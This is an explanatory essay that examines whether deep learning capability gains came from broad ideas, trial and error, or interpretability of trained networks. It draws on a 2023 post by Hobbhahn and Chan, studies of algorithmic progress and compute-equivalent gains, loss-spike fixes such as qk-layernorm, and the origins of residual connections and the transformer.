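# Where deep learning's capability gains came from: broad ideas, trial and error, and the study of trained networks

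## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Deep learning is a branch of machine learning that uses large amounts of data to train neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Since the early 2010s it has produced systems that recognize images, translate text, write software and hold conversations. Some of that progress came from more hardware and data, and the rest came from changes of method, such as new network designs and better training procedures. A capability advance is a change that lets AI systems do more, or do the same with less training or running cost. Researchers disagree about where such advances come from, and part of the dispute concerns interpretability, the study of what a trained network's internal parts represent and compute.

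In a 2023 blog post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote that most capability advances had come from "a mix of high-level insights and trial and error", not from a detailed understanding of neural networks. They also made a narrower claim, that work interpreting concrete networks had been "counterfactually responsible for very few capability gains". A concrete network is one particular trained model, as opposed to a design that many models share. Work is counterfactually responsible for a gain if the gain would have come later, or not at all, without it. Hobbhahn and Chan made an exception for two papers, whose authors had confirmed that an interpretability finding by the AI company Anthropic was a core motivation.

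The claim was an aside in a post about the risks of publishing research in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of the field that tries to recover the step-by-step computation inside a network. Some people feared that publishing this research would help companies build powerful systems faster than it helped anyone make them safe. Chan later recalled, in a comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, that alarm on Twitter over one new architecture had started the conversation behind the post. He and Hobbhahn recommended showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They didn't list or count advances, so the historical claim rests on their reading of the field. Several researchers whose opinions they collected agreed with that reading. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, thought the field had so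 far had little impact on capabilities or on safety, mostly because "we aren't very good at it". A contributor who signed as Lucius wrote that people had found current architectures mostly through guesswork.

"Most" and "very few" are counts, which can mislead here because advances differ in importance. Hobbhahn and Chan themselves warn that a small number of findings have disproportionately large effects. If one advance in fifty came from interpretability and that one was the transformer, the claim would be true but would understate interpretability's contribution.

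They describe three routes from interpretability to capabilities. The most direct is an insight from the interpretability work itself, as when an attempt to make a network easier to read also makes it perform better. They knew of no such case; the nearest was a network design that gained readability with almost no loss of performance. Stephen Casper, another contributor, thought that making a network more readable usually lowers its performance. Interpretability can also motivate someone else's insight, as when a researcher reads a finding about existing networks and designs a new one with it in mind. Both excepted papers are examples of this second route. Finally, interpretability tools could speed up ordinary capability work. A team that could reliably detect whether its model had learned a given concept could adjust the training and check again, and so need fewer rounds. This last route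 is probably the hardest to trace, since a company that debugs a model with an internal tool need not publish anything that credits the tool.

### Inside a neural network

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they stay fixed while the finished model runs. Each layer combines its input with its weights and passes the result to the next layer. These intermediate results are called activations, and they change with every input.

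Training sets the weights. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training loss is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The training program computes a gradient from the loss on a batch of examples. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction of change that would raise the loss fastest, and the program moves every weight a small step the other way. The learning rate scales the step. After many thousands of steps the model predicts well, but nobody has written down how it does so, and interpretability researchers try to work that out.

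Until about 2017, a common network for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network. It reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, the hidden state, with gates that control what to keep and what to drop. As Chan explained in a March 2024 note, recurrent networks take little compute to run because the next output depends only on the latest hidden state and the latest token. But they are very hard to train. Each hidden state depends on the one before it, so the hardware cannot process a sequence in parallel. The gradient also has to pass back through as many steps as the sequence has tokens, shrinking toward zero or growing far too large on the way. Chan wrote that, in practice, recurrent networks could not be trained on sequences of more than a few hundred tokens.

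The transformer, which replaced the LSTM, drops the running summary and lets each position look directly at other positions. This operation is attention. From the activations at each position $i$ the network computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, all of them lists of numbers, and then

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\langle q_i, k_j\rangle}{\sqrt{d_h}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{z_{ij}}}{\sum_m e^{z_{im}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j .$$

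The attention logit $z_{ij}$ measures how well the query at position $i$ matches the key at position $j$, and $d_h$ is the length of the query and key lists. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the logits into positive attention weights that sum to 1. The output $o_i$ is the average of the values, weighted by these attention weights. Each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel. Training can process all positions at once, which suits modern hardware, but at run time each new token takes time and memory that grow with the length of the text so far.

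### Four sources of an advance

A high-level insight is a general idea about what should work, such as "let every position attend to every other." A person can have one without examining a trained model. Trial and error means trying many changes and keeping those that improve a measured score, whether or not anyone knows why they do. Mathematical theory derives a change from equations. One example is µParam, Yang and Hu's rules for scaling a network's settings as its layers widen, so that the best learning rate for a small model remains the best for a larger one. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* and found that the best learning rate did stay the same across model sizes, but the loss did not improve. The last source, inspection of concrete networks, means looking at a particular model's weights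 and activations and learning something that suggests a change.

According to the 2023 claim, most of the gains came from broad ideas and trial and error, and very little came from the study of trained networks. The claim leaves out theory. It also treats the three sources as separable, but a common engineering problem shows how easily they overlap.

### A training run that diverges

During training, the loss sometimes jumps after falling for days. It may recover on its own or never recover, and in a large run the lost time is expensive. The crudest response requires only the loss curve. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the team training Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model saw roughly 20 spikes, and each time returned to a saved copy from about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch of data that had triggered the spike. The logs of OPT, another large language model, record similar trouble,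 which its developers handled by lowering the learning rate before restarting.

Engineers still work this way. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a 375-billion-parameter model whose developers responded to a spike by resuming training from the latest saved copy. In one stretch, the run resumed from the same copy more than forty times and got past the spike only after an engineer went back a further 500 steps. This is trial and error, which works without anyone knowing the cause but has limits. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) reports an experiment that skipped every batch with an abnormally high loss, and the spikes came back later. This suggests that the spikes come from an underlying instability in the model's weights and in the state of its optimizer (the program that updates the weights), not from individual batches.

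In theory, a loss can jump when the learning rate is too high for the loss's curvature. If the loss is shaped like a valley with curvature $\lambda$ at the bottom, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the bottom by $1 - \eta\lambda$. When $\eta\lambda$ is greater than 2, every step overshoots and lands farther away than it started. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) gives an example with two weights and a learning rate of 0.95. The loss rises tenfold within two steps, then settles in a gentler part of the valley, where the curvature is 2.01, just under the limit of 2/0.95, or about 2.11. Whether spikes in large runs have this cause is an open question.

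Another approach is to measure something inside the network. When Dehghani and colleagues trained an image model with 22 billion parameters, they saw that the attention logits had become very large. This makes the softmax put nearly all its weight on a single position, and training fails. Their fix, qk-layernorm, rescales the queries and keys before the network compares them. Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the failure in small models at high learning rates, and the same fix worked, allowing a model with 1.2 billion parameters to train at a learning rate of 0.3. They traced the growth in the logits to the queries and keys getting longer, and saw no sign that the queries and keys were pointing more closely in the same direction. They also extrapolated the trend in the largest logit to predict that a bigger model would fail at a learning rate of 0.01, and it did when they ran it. Such a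 fix can amount to a capability advance. *Methods of improving LLM training stability* (2024) reports two variants that tolerate a learning rate 1.5 times higher than qk-layernorm alone allows.

*Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) gives the most detailed diagnosis. For over two years, people had reported that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, broke down after several thousand steps when they used flash attention, a memory-saving way of computing attention, in a 16-bit number format. Qiu and Yao replayed the same data in the same order and changed one thing at a time. Training still failed when only the second layer used flash attention, and replacing flash attention in just that layer prevented the failure. Computing the output of six of that layer's twelve attention heads more precisely also restored stability.

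They traced the problem in the worst attention head to rounding errors. When several positions tied for the highest logit, the computation contained several weights of exactly 1. Adding up the corresponding values, which were mostly negative in the affected dimensions, then produced rounding errors in a consistent direction. These errors pushed the model's parameters in nearly the same direction at each step, so they accumulated instead of cancelling as they normally would. A small change to the softmax, which leaves the result identical in exact arithmetic, kept training stable for 600,000 steps.

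Qiu and Yao studied one failure in one family of small models, and they say the result may not carry over to larger ones. Developers of large models were already normalizing queries and keys, which Qiu and Yao suggest works partly by breaking up the pattern that lets rounding errors accumulate. The detailed explanation therefore came after a working fix, roughly as Hobbhahn and Chan would have predicted.

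In the ordinary use of the word, interpretability surely includes recovering what a particular attention head computes, but not reading a loss curve. Attention logits are a borderline case because they are internal to the network, but one can plot their maximum without knowing what the model is attending to. Qiu and Yao's account goes down to single bits, but it also doesn't depend on knowing what the worst head contributes to the model's predictions. A comment under *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* proposes a middle definition that would include both, by counting any method that uses more than a model's inputs and outputs to predict or describe its behaviour.

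The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts uses "interpretability" in the broadest sense. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), he holds that "all major innovations derive from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave", and he counts informal analysis, mixed with intuition and experiment, as interpretability work. On that definition the 2023 claim, like any similar claim, is almost automatically false, because an engineer who looks at a loss curve before deciding what to try next is already doing interpretability. If the term covers only a full reconstruction of a network's computation, which is the strictest sense, the claim was almost sure to hold in 2023, because researchers had reconstructed very little. It is more useful to keep "interpretability" for the study of a trained network's internal parts and to call everything wider, including the study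 of loss curves and error patterns, analysis in the broad sense. The remaining disagreement is then mostly about cases where people looked inside a network without fully reconstructing its computation.

### Three questions and the evidence for them

The claim bundles together three questions: which changes mattered, how people found them, and whether someone would have found them anyway.

Experiments can show which changes mattered. To learn what qk-layernorm contributes, researchers train the same model with and without it and compare the results, which is called an ablation. For longer stretches of history, the usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute (the number of arithmetic operations) needed to reach the same performance. Neither measurement shows where a method came from, because a method found by a lucky guess can have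 the same gain as one derived from a worked-out theory.

The evidence for how a result was discovered is historical, such as papers, training logs, citations and the recollections of the people involved, and it needs to be read with care. Authors write up a result after they know that it works, so they can easily present a guess as a deduction. A citation may acknowledge a real influence or may be a courtesy. Surveys can show what researchers believe influenced them, but those beliefs may be wrong.

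Nobody can rerun history to see what would have happened without a given line of research, so answers to the last question are always partly argument, though some evidence helps. If two groups reach an idea independently within months, neither was indispensable. If an interpretability method and a baseline, the standard method it is compared with, do equally well on a task, the field could have managed without the interpretability method on that task. Sometimes a fix was published before the diagnosis that led others to it. Dehghani and colleagues arrived at qk-layernorm after monitoring attention logits, but Henry and colleagues had published a form of query-key normalization in 2020, so the measurement may have sped up its use in large models without being needed for the idea.

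Chan reasoned this way in his 2024 note about Mamba, a newer architecture. He accepted that interpretability had helped inspire its designers but doubted, without being sure, that it deserved much of the credit, because studying how models handle toy tasks was an older idea. The two exceptions in the 2023 post have not had the same scrutiny. Their authors say that Anthropic's finding motivated them, which is good evidence of how they came to their designs but does not establish that the designs would have come later, or not at all, without it.

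## Which changes account for the measured progress

If a few changes produced most of the gains, the 2023 claim depends almost entirely on how people found those few. It therefore helps to know how much each change contributed before looking at how it was found. Researchers usually express these contributions as compute-equivalent gains, and all the measurements here are for language models.

Take an old training method $A$ and a new one $A'$. A method here means everything except the amount of compute: the architecture, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, and the way the developer splits the budget between a larger model and more text. The compute-equivalent gain of $A'$ over $A$ is the function $f$ for which

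$$\text{performance}\big(A',\ C/f(C)\big) = \text{performance}\big(A,\ C\big).$$

If $f(10^{20}) = 2$, the new method needs $5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP to match the old one's performance at $10^{20}$. Most earlier studies treated $f$ as a single number. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) treats it as a function of the compute budget $C$, because some improvements are scale-dependent, meaning that the factor by which they reduce compute changes with the budget.

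### Estimates from published models

The cheapest way to measure progress is to train almost nothing and compare models that already exist. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, assembled 231 usable models from 2012 to 2023, each with a known size, amount of training text and loss on a standard test text. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss $L$ from the number of weights $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

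$$L = E + \frac{a}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{b}{D^{\beta}}$$

$E$ is the loss that no model can avoid, and the remaining letters are constants to fit. More weights and more text both lower the loss, with diminishing returns. Ho and colleagues then added time. After $t$ years of progress, each weight counts as $e^{g_N t}$ weights and each token as $e^{g_D t}$ tokens, so an old formula with a newer date predicts a lower loss. Training takes roughly $6ND$ operations, and the compute needed for a fixed loss therefore halves every

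$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{g_N + g_D}$$

years. Their best estimate of $T$ was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Extrapolating such a trend gives the well-known estimate that better methods improved performance between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have. (Later papers usually give the period as 2012–2023, the span of the dataset.) Compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so even on this estimate, scaling up contributed more than better methods did.

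The 22,000-fold figure is much less certain than it looks, because the halving time is in an exponent. Over nine years, the gain is about 190-fold if the halving time is 14.3 months and about 17 million-fold if it is 4.5 months. Ho and colleagues also warn that no comparison within their data shows even a 10,000-fold saving. They would hardly expect one, since nobody trained language models on very large budgets in the early years. The fit also doesn't separate gains from better text and gains from better use of the same text, because $g_D$ includes both.

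A more basic problem is that the formula wrongly assumes all developers in a given year have equally good methods. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows how this can bias the estimate. Developers choose how much data to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods also train on more data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and underestimates progress. But developers with much better methods might use less data because they can beat their rivals without more, in which case the fit overestimates progress. Whitfill simulated both cases using the real dataset sizes and dates from Ho and colleagues and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. A correlation of 0.5 between data and the unobserved quality of methods produced an estimate of 16.5% a year, and a correlation of −0.5 produced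 93%.

One comparison suggests that the estimated rate of progress is biased upward. Experiments that hold the method fixed put $\beta$ at about 0.37, while the fit to published models put it near 0.04. The estimated rate has $\beta$ in its denominator, so a value nine times too small would make progress look about nine times too fast. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and taken literally it implies too little progress. At a ninth of the rate, the 22,000-fold gain would be $22{,}000^{1/9}$, or about threefold, which is less than the central estimates for the transformer alone. Ho and colleagues attribute the low $\beta$ to the range of their data, since most of their models fall where steep and shallow scaling laws look alike. Some of the ninefold discrepancy is therefore probably not bias, though nobody has shown how much.

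Anson Ho himself later called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal", in a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in the field. The published estimates he collected range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Some were made without statistical analysis, by finding successive models that reach the same level of performance with less training compute. This method can be badly wrong when there are few data points. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and matched its performance with about a fifth of the training compute, which works out to a gain of $5^{12}$-fold a year, or more than 240 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which replaces loss with an estimated capability score, also reports that direct comparisons give a very wide range of estimates, and that there is too little data to check whether gains depend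 on scale.

Ho himself guessed that efficiency improves around tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, counting gains from data and from the training that follows the initial phase on raw text. He was suspicious of this guess. It implies a millionfold gain over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open model, yet both are transformers, and the differences between them seem too small to account for that. He suggested that better data and improvements whose benefit grows with the amount of compute might explain the gain.

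### Training the old designs again

Experiments avoid Whitfill's problem because the experimenter decides how much compute each method gets. Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations on a small transformer of 3.6 million weights. They swapped one component at a time for an older or simpler alternative and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. SwiGLU, a newer version of the nonlinear step inside each layer, cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. Rotary position encoding, which gives attention the order of the tokens, reduced it by a factor of 1.44 compared with the original 2017 scheme. Rescaling the activations before each attention step instead of afterwards reduced it by a factor of 1.87, and the AdamW optimizer by a factor of 1.67 compared with a plainer form of gradient descent. The choice among common learning-rate schedules made less than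 5% difference.

These factors don't multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer with four of the newer components reverted at once. Multiplying the separate results predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. In the comparison with an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold. The researchers explain this by saying that components suit one another, and they compare the ablations to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T did, which would make the engine seem responsible for more of the difference than it is. Adding up many published improvements will therefore probably overestimate the total gain.

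The total gain at this scale is small. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the measured 7.9 by rough estimates from other papers: 2 for mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the network for each token), 3 for better datasets, and about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is 76, about 290 times smaller than 22,000.

They then looked for the missing factor at larger scales. They trained LSTMs of up to 20.5 million weights and transformers of up to 29 million, on the same web text, and fitted a curve through the best loss at each budget:

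$$L - 1.9 = k\,C^{-s}$$

Here 1.9 is their estimate of the unavoidable loss. The exponent $s$, which sets how fast the loss falls as compute grows, came out at 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Setting two such curves equal gives the compute-equivalent gain,

$$f(C) = \left(\frac{k_{\text{old}}}{k_{\text{new}}}\right)^{1/s_{\text{new}}} C^{\,1 - s_{\text{old}}/s_{\text{new}}}.$$

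When the exponents are equal, $C$ drops out and the gain is the same at every budget. The exponents are nearly equal for the Retro and modern transformers. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, $1 - 0.067/0.093$ is about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with every tenfold increase in the LSTM's budget. The gain was 7.9-fold at the loss used for the ablations and 29-fold at a lower loss. According to the curves, it was about 77-fold at the budgets of 2017, when the transformer appeared.

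Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, the switch between two rules for splitting a compute budget between model size and training text. The 2020 rule of Kaplan and colleagues put most of any extra compute into a larger model. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 increases the model and the text in equal proportion. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the Chinchilla formula and did not test it experimentally. The two rules are nearly equivalent at $10^{20}$ FLOP, where the calculated gain is about 1.2-fold. The gain reaches 3.7-fold at $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which they take as representative of notable models in 2023.

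Gains from separate changes multiply, so each change's share of the total has to be measured on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a tenfold gain is half of a hundredfold gain.

| Change | Gain | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, sized by the Kaplan rule | 352 | 5.86 | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 1.31 | 16% |
| Scale-independent changes, with mixture-of-experts | 2.6 | 0.96 | 12% |
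| Together | about 3,360 | 8.13 | 100% |

Two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. The remaining 12% comes from everything else on the list, including several components that now appear in most large models. The total still falls short of 22,000 by a factor of about 6.5.

Measured efficiency can improve steadily without a steady flow of new ideas. Byrnes (2026) gives an example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer is $N$ times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018 compute budgets and $10N$ times as efficient at 2025 budgets, and nobody changes either design in between. Methods would appear to improve tenfold over those seven years when measured against the LSTM, even though nobody had a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers. The models' efficiency grows 63%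 a year relative to an LSTM but does not grow relative to an ordinary transformer.

One commenter under Byrnes's post doubted that the estimate from published models contains this error. The commenter argued that the data include transformers of various sizes from various years, so the fit should find no progress if later ones did no better than earlier ones on the same compute. That is right in principle, but compute budgets rose over the same years, which makes the effect of a model's date hard to separate from the effect of its compute.

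### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating two fitted lines far beyond the measurements. The published exponents reproduce it only if the transformer's budget is $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. An LSTM would then need about 1,300 times as much, or $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, to reach the same loss. By the $6ND$ rule, the largest LSTM that Gundlach and colleagues trained used around $10^{17}$ FLOP. The LSTM line therefore extends about eight orders of magnitude beyond the last measured point, and a slight bend anywhere along it would change the figure.

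Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is to the gap between the two exponents. Making the gap 25% larger or smaller, while holding the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP to its measured value, gives a range of 485 to 35,860. Holding the coefficient $k$ fixed instead gives a range of 17 to 2.16 million, but this test is harsher than it should be because it also changes the predicted loss in the region where they had measurements. In both tests, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the total. I would therefore trust the ranking much more than the total of 3,360.

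The LSTM baseline may also have been less well tuned than the transformer. Researchers have spent years learning how to tune transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, so better settings might narrow the gap. Similarly, plain gradient descent was considered hopeless for transformers until later work found settings that made it perform nearly as well as the Adam family of optimizers. However, all their runs used sequences of 128 tokens, and transformers probably gain more on longer texts, where recurrent networks struggle.

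Some outside evidence supports the 77-fold gain at the 2017 end of the line. Ho and colleagues cite Hernandez and Brown's finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent model with 61 times less compute, which is close, although the task was different (English–French translation). Ho and colleagues' own fit gave the transformer only a 7.2-fold gain, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but they treated the gain as nearly constant across compute budgets, so the figure averages over small and large models. Earlier studies disagree on whether architectures differ in their scaling exponents at all. Several found little difference, while one on speech found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs did.

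The paper's numbers also changed between versions. Epoch AI's essay relies on an earlier version, whose total was more than 20,000-fold at $10^{23}$ FLOP and seemed to explain all of the older estimate. Part of the difference comes from the larger compute budget, but the fits also changed. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), which also uses the earlier version, gives the transformer's gain at 2017 budgets as 91-fold, while the current version gives 77-fold.

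In the same notes, Forethought questions the small entry for mixture-of-experts. Gundlach and colleagues took a flat factor of 2 from the literature, but Forethought cites two other papers whose estimates grow with compute, one reaching 7 at $10^{22}$ FLOP and the other 20 at $10^{20}$. Replacing 2 with 7 would make the progress depend even more on scale and raise the total from 3,360 to nearly 12,000. That is within a factor of two of 22,000, but the error bars on both numbers are large enough that even a match would mean little.

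### Better data

Every run in the scaling experiments used the same collection of web text, so the 3,360-fold total includes no gain from data. An experiment published in September 2026 varied the data as well. The researchers trained small models using combinations of seven openly published training recipes, from GPT-2's to OLMo-2's, and seven public text collections, all dating from 2019 to 2025. The oldest collection, OpenWebText, holds about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, is a far larger web crawl filtered with a trained classifier. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so the researchers scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

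At $10^{19}$ FLOP, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. Making both changes gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is only a third of the 44-fold gain expected if the two separate gains multiplied. The overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found among components of a model therefore seems to occur between models and data too, at least when measured in compute.

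The two results are compatible because they cover different changes, although one experiment credits architecture and the other credits data. GPT-2 is already a transformer, so the 2026 experiment leaves out the largest entry in the table above. The experimenters also searched for the best split between model size and text for every recipe, which removes the gain from the Chinchilla rule. The remaining model changes gave small gains in both studies, 1.33-fold in Gundlach and colleagues' comparison and 3.7-fold in the 2026 experiment. Gundlach and colleagues had held the text constant, so their comparison did not measure gains from data. The transformer was the largest change of the 2010s, but among the changes to open pretraining since 2019, the text mattered more than the design at small scale.

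The small scale is a limitation, because a small model has little capacity to waste and benefits from careful selection, while a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text and may need the quantity. Forethought cites a paper claiming that filtering becomes less valuable as compute grows, until the best policy is not to filter at all. The choice of benchmarks also matters. The Pile, a 2020 collection with many scientific papers, legal opinions and computer programs, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because multiple-choice questions in everyday English test little of what the Pile contains. It might have beaten OpenWebText on a test of programming.

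People who work on training had pointed to data as an explanation before anyone ran this experiment. Qwen3, a 2025 open model, has nearly the same architecture as Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better, and the most visible difference is the training text. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, much of it written by other models and aimed at the tasks they want their models to do. They also buy training data. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which sells it, had revenue of over a billion dollars.

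Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can produce especially large gains in compute efficiency. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model, BERT, with about 3% of BERT's training compute. But estimates of these gains usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model. Because distillation needs that model first, it reduces the compute needed for existing capabilities but does less to advance the most capable models.

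Byrnes acknowledges that he has never trained a language model, but his accounting usefully separates factors that others lump together. He guesses that changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the correction of the Kaplan rule, account for less than a tenfold improvement. He counts separately the techniques that make long texts practical to process, and also engineering for particular hardware, which he thinks can yield only limited gains because a chip can't exceed 100% of its capacity. He thinks distillation mainly explains why models of a given quality have become cheaper to run.

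Byrnes checked his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms, 2.5 to engineering and 8 to better data. These multiply to 600, but he chose the last three to fit, so the example shows only that his account is possible.

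A commenter objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested about six innovations when the field had produced more than forty. A co-author replied that most of the others came after 2023, when the study's coverage ends. As an example of a large gain without distillation or synthetic text, the commenter cited Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model that matches two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on roughly twenty times as much text from books. Neither could settle the disagreement, because nobody outside DeepMind can retrain Gopher on the other dataset. The case still supports Whitfill's complaint, because the older model is more efficient.

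### Gains that training efficiency misses

The decompositions above all leave out reinforcement learning, which is their largest omission. Since 2024 developers have trained models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. The model writes out a long chain of reasoning, and training makes the attempts that end in a correct answer more likely. Forethought considers this probably the greatest single leap in performance of the last few years. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the first reasoning models improved performance as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have, but cost much more to run.

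Nobody has measured how the gain from reinforcement learning varies with scale. Developers publish little about the compute they spend after pretraining, and a clean comparison is difficult because the results also depend on every earlier stage of training. Forethought expects the gain to depend strongly on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by chance before training can reinforce its successes. This argument is plausible but hasn't been tested.

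Compute-equivalent gain also undervalues changes that make training possible without reducing the compute it needs. FlashAttention computes the same attention in less time and memory but hardly changes the number of operations. Instruction tuning, which teaches a model to do what a user asks, changes what people can use the model for but not its pretraining efficiency. The most relevant examples are fixes for instability, such as qk-layernorm, which Dehghani and colleagues adopted after monitoring attention logits. It would probably show a gain factor close to 1 in a small ablation, where training rarely diverges, but a large run may fail without it. If the study of trained networks has helped mostly by preventing such failures, a table of compute-equivalent gains will understate its contribution.

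Nor do these sizes show how anyone found the changes, the transformer included.

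## How the most important changes were found

Original papers usually describe the problem researchers started from and the results that convinced them. Some also report measurements taken inside a network, which are the most relevant to the 2023 claim. The earliest of the major changes, the residual connection, came from image recognition in 2015, and every layer of the transformer uses it.

### Residual connections

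By 2015, image networks with more layers generally did better, but only up to a point. In *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) trained ordinary networks on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The 18-layer network misclassified 27.94% of the test images, and the 34-layer network misclassified 28.54%. The deeper network also made more errors on its training images, so the problem wasn't overfitting, in which a network learns its training images too closely and then fails on new ones.

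He and colleagues showed with a thought experiment why this was odd. Take the trained 18-layer network and add 16 layers that pass their input along unchanged. The result has 34 layers and exactly the same error, so a 34-layer network can always do at least as well as an 18-layer one. The training procedure was failing to find a solution that certainly existed. Their remedy was to make "do nothing" easy to learn. A block of layers with input $x$ normally has to compute its whole output. In a residual network, it computes only a correction $F(x)$, and a shortcut adds the input back:

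$$y = F(x) + x .$$

If the weights inside $F$ shrink to zero, the block passes its input through unchanged. The shortcut adds no weights and almost no computation, so networks with and without it could be compared fairly. With shortcuts, the 34-layer network's error fell to 25.03%, while the 18-layer network's barely changed. On a smaller dataset, a plain 110-layer network had an error above 60%, and a residual network of the same depth reached 6.43%. A group of residual networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet competition.

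Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were probably not why their deep plain networks trained poorly, though people often describe residual connections as a cure for them. Gradients vanish when the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many steps. Sepp Hochreiter and others had analysed this problem in recurrent networks years earlier, but He and colleagues thought that better starting weights and a technique called batch normalization had largely solved it. The gradients they measured in their plain networks were of healthy size. Training three times as long didn't fix the plain networks either. They guessed that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly and left the reason to future work.

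They also measured how strongly each layer responded in trained networks. The responses were generally smaller in residual networks, as one would expect if each block makes a small correction. He and colleagues therefore looked inside trained networks to rule out one cause and to check an idea they already had. Neither measurement required knowing what any layer represented. The idea came from a pattern of errors and an argument about what a deeper network could compute, so it is a high-level insight that began with analysis in the broad sense.

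Residual connections would probably have arrived without Kaiming He and colleagues. At about the same time, another group published highway networks, which also had shortcuts but controlled them with gates like those in an LSTM. He and colleagues noted that highway networks had not shown gains beyond 100 layers, so the simpler, ungated version did add something.

### Batch normalization and its disputed rationale

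The residual networks also depended on batch normalization, which Ioffe and Szegedy had published earlier in 2015. It subtracts each activation's average over the current batch of training examples and divides by the spread. Kaiming He and colleagues applied it after every convolution, the operation that image networks use to scan a picture. They credited batch normalization and better starting weights with letting networks of tens of layers begin to converge.

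The title of Ioffe and Szegedy's paper says that batch normalization works by "reducing internal covariate shift". As training changes the weights of the early layers, the inputs to the later layers keep shifting, so the later layers have to keep adapting. Normalization should reduce this shift. In 2018, Santurkar and colleagues disputed that this is why the method helps.

The dispute affects how far batch normalization counts as a success for high-level insight. Its inventors had a general idea about what was wrong with training, built a remedy and saw it work. If the idea was mistaken, it still led them to the method, but the reason to keep the method was its measured results. Kaiming He and colleagues didn't need the explanation to be right, because they relied on a narrower property, that normalized signals don't die out on their way through the network.

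### The transformer

The largest change in the previous section's accounting, replacing recurrent networks with self-attention, began because recurrent networks were too slow. The transformer paper credits Jakob Uszkoreit with proposing the change, and he describes its origin at length in Pande, Uszkoreit and Webb (2023), *Using AI to Take Bio Farther with Jakob Uszkoreit*, a podcast transcript. About two years before the paper, the best translation systems were recurrent and made poor use of modern chips. As far as Uszkoreit knew, Google's first neural translation system was too slow to ever be trained on all the text Google had collected for it.

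Uszkoreit's group was then working on problems from web search, where there was a thousand to ten thousand times more text. Very simple networks kept beating LSTMs there. Some treated a sentence as a "bag of words" and ignored the order, so they could not tell "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". But the simple networks trained ten to a hundred times faster, so they could learn from far more text. He concluded that a better design would process all positions in parallel, as these networks did, without giving up the structure of the sentence.

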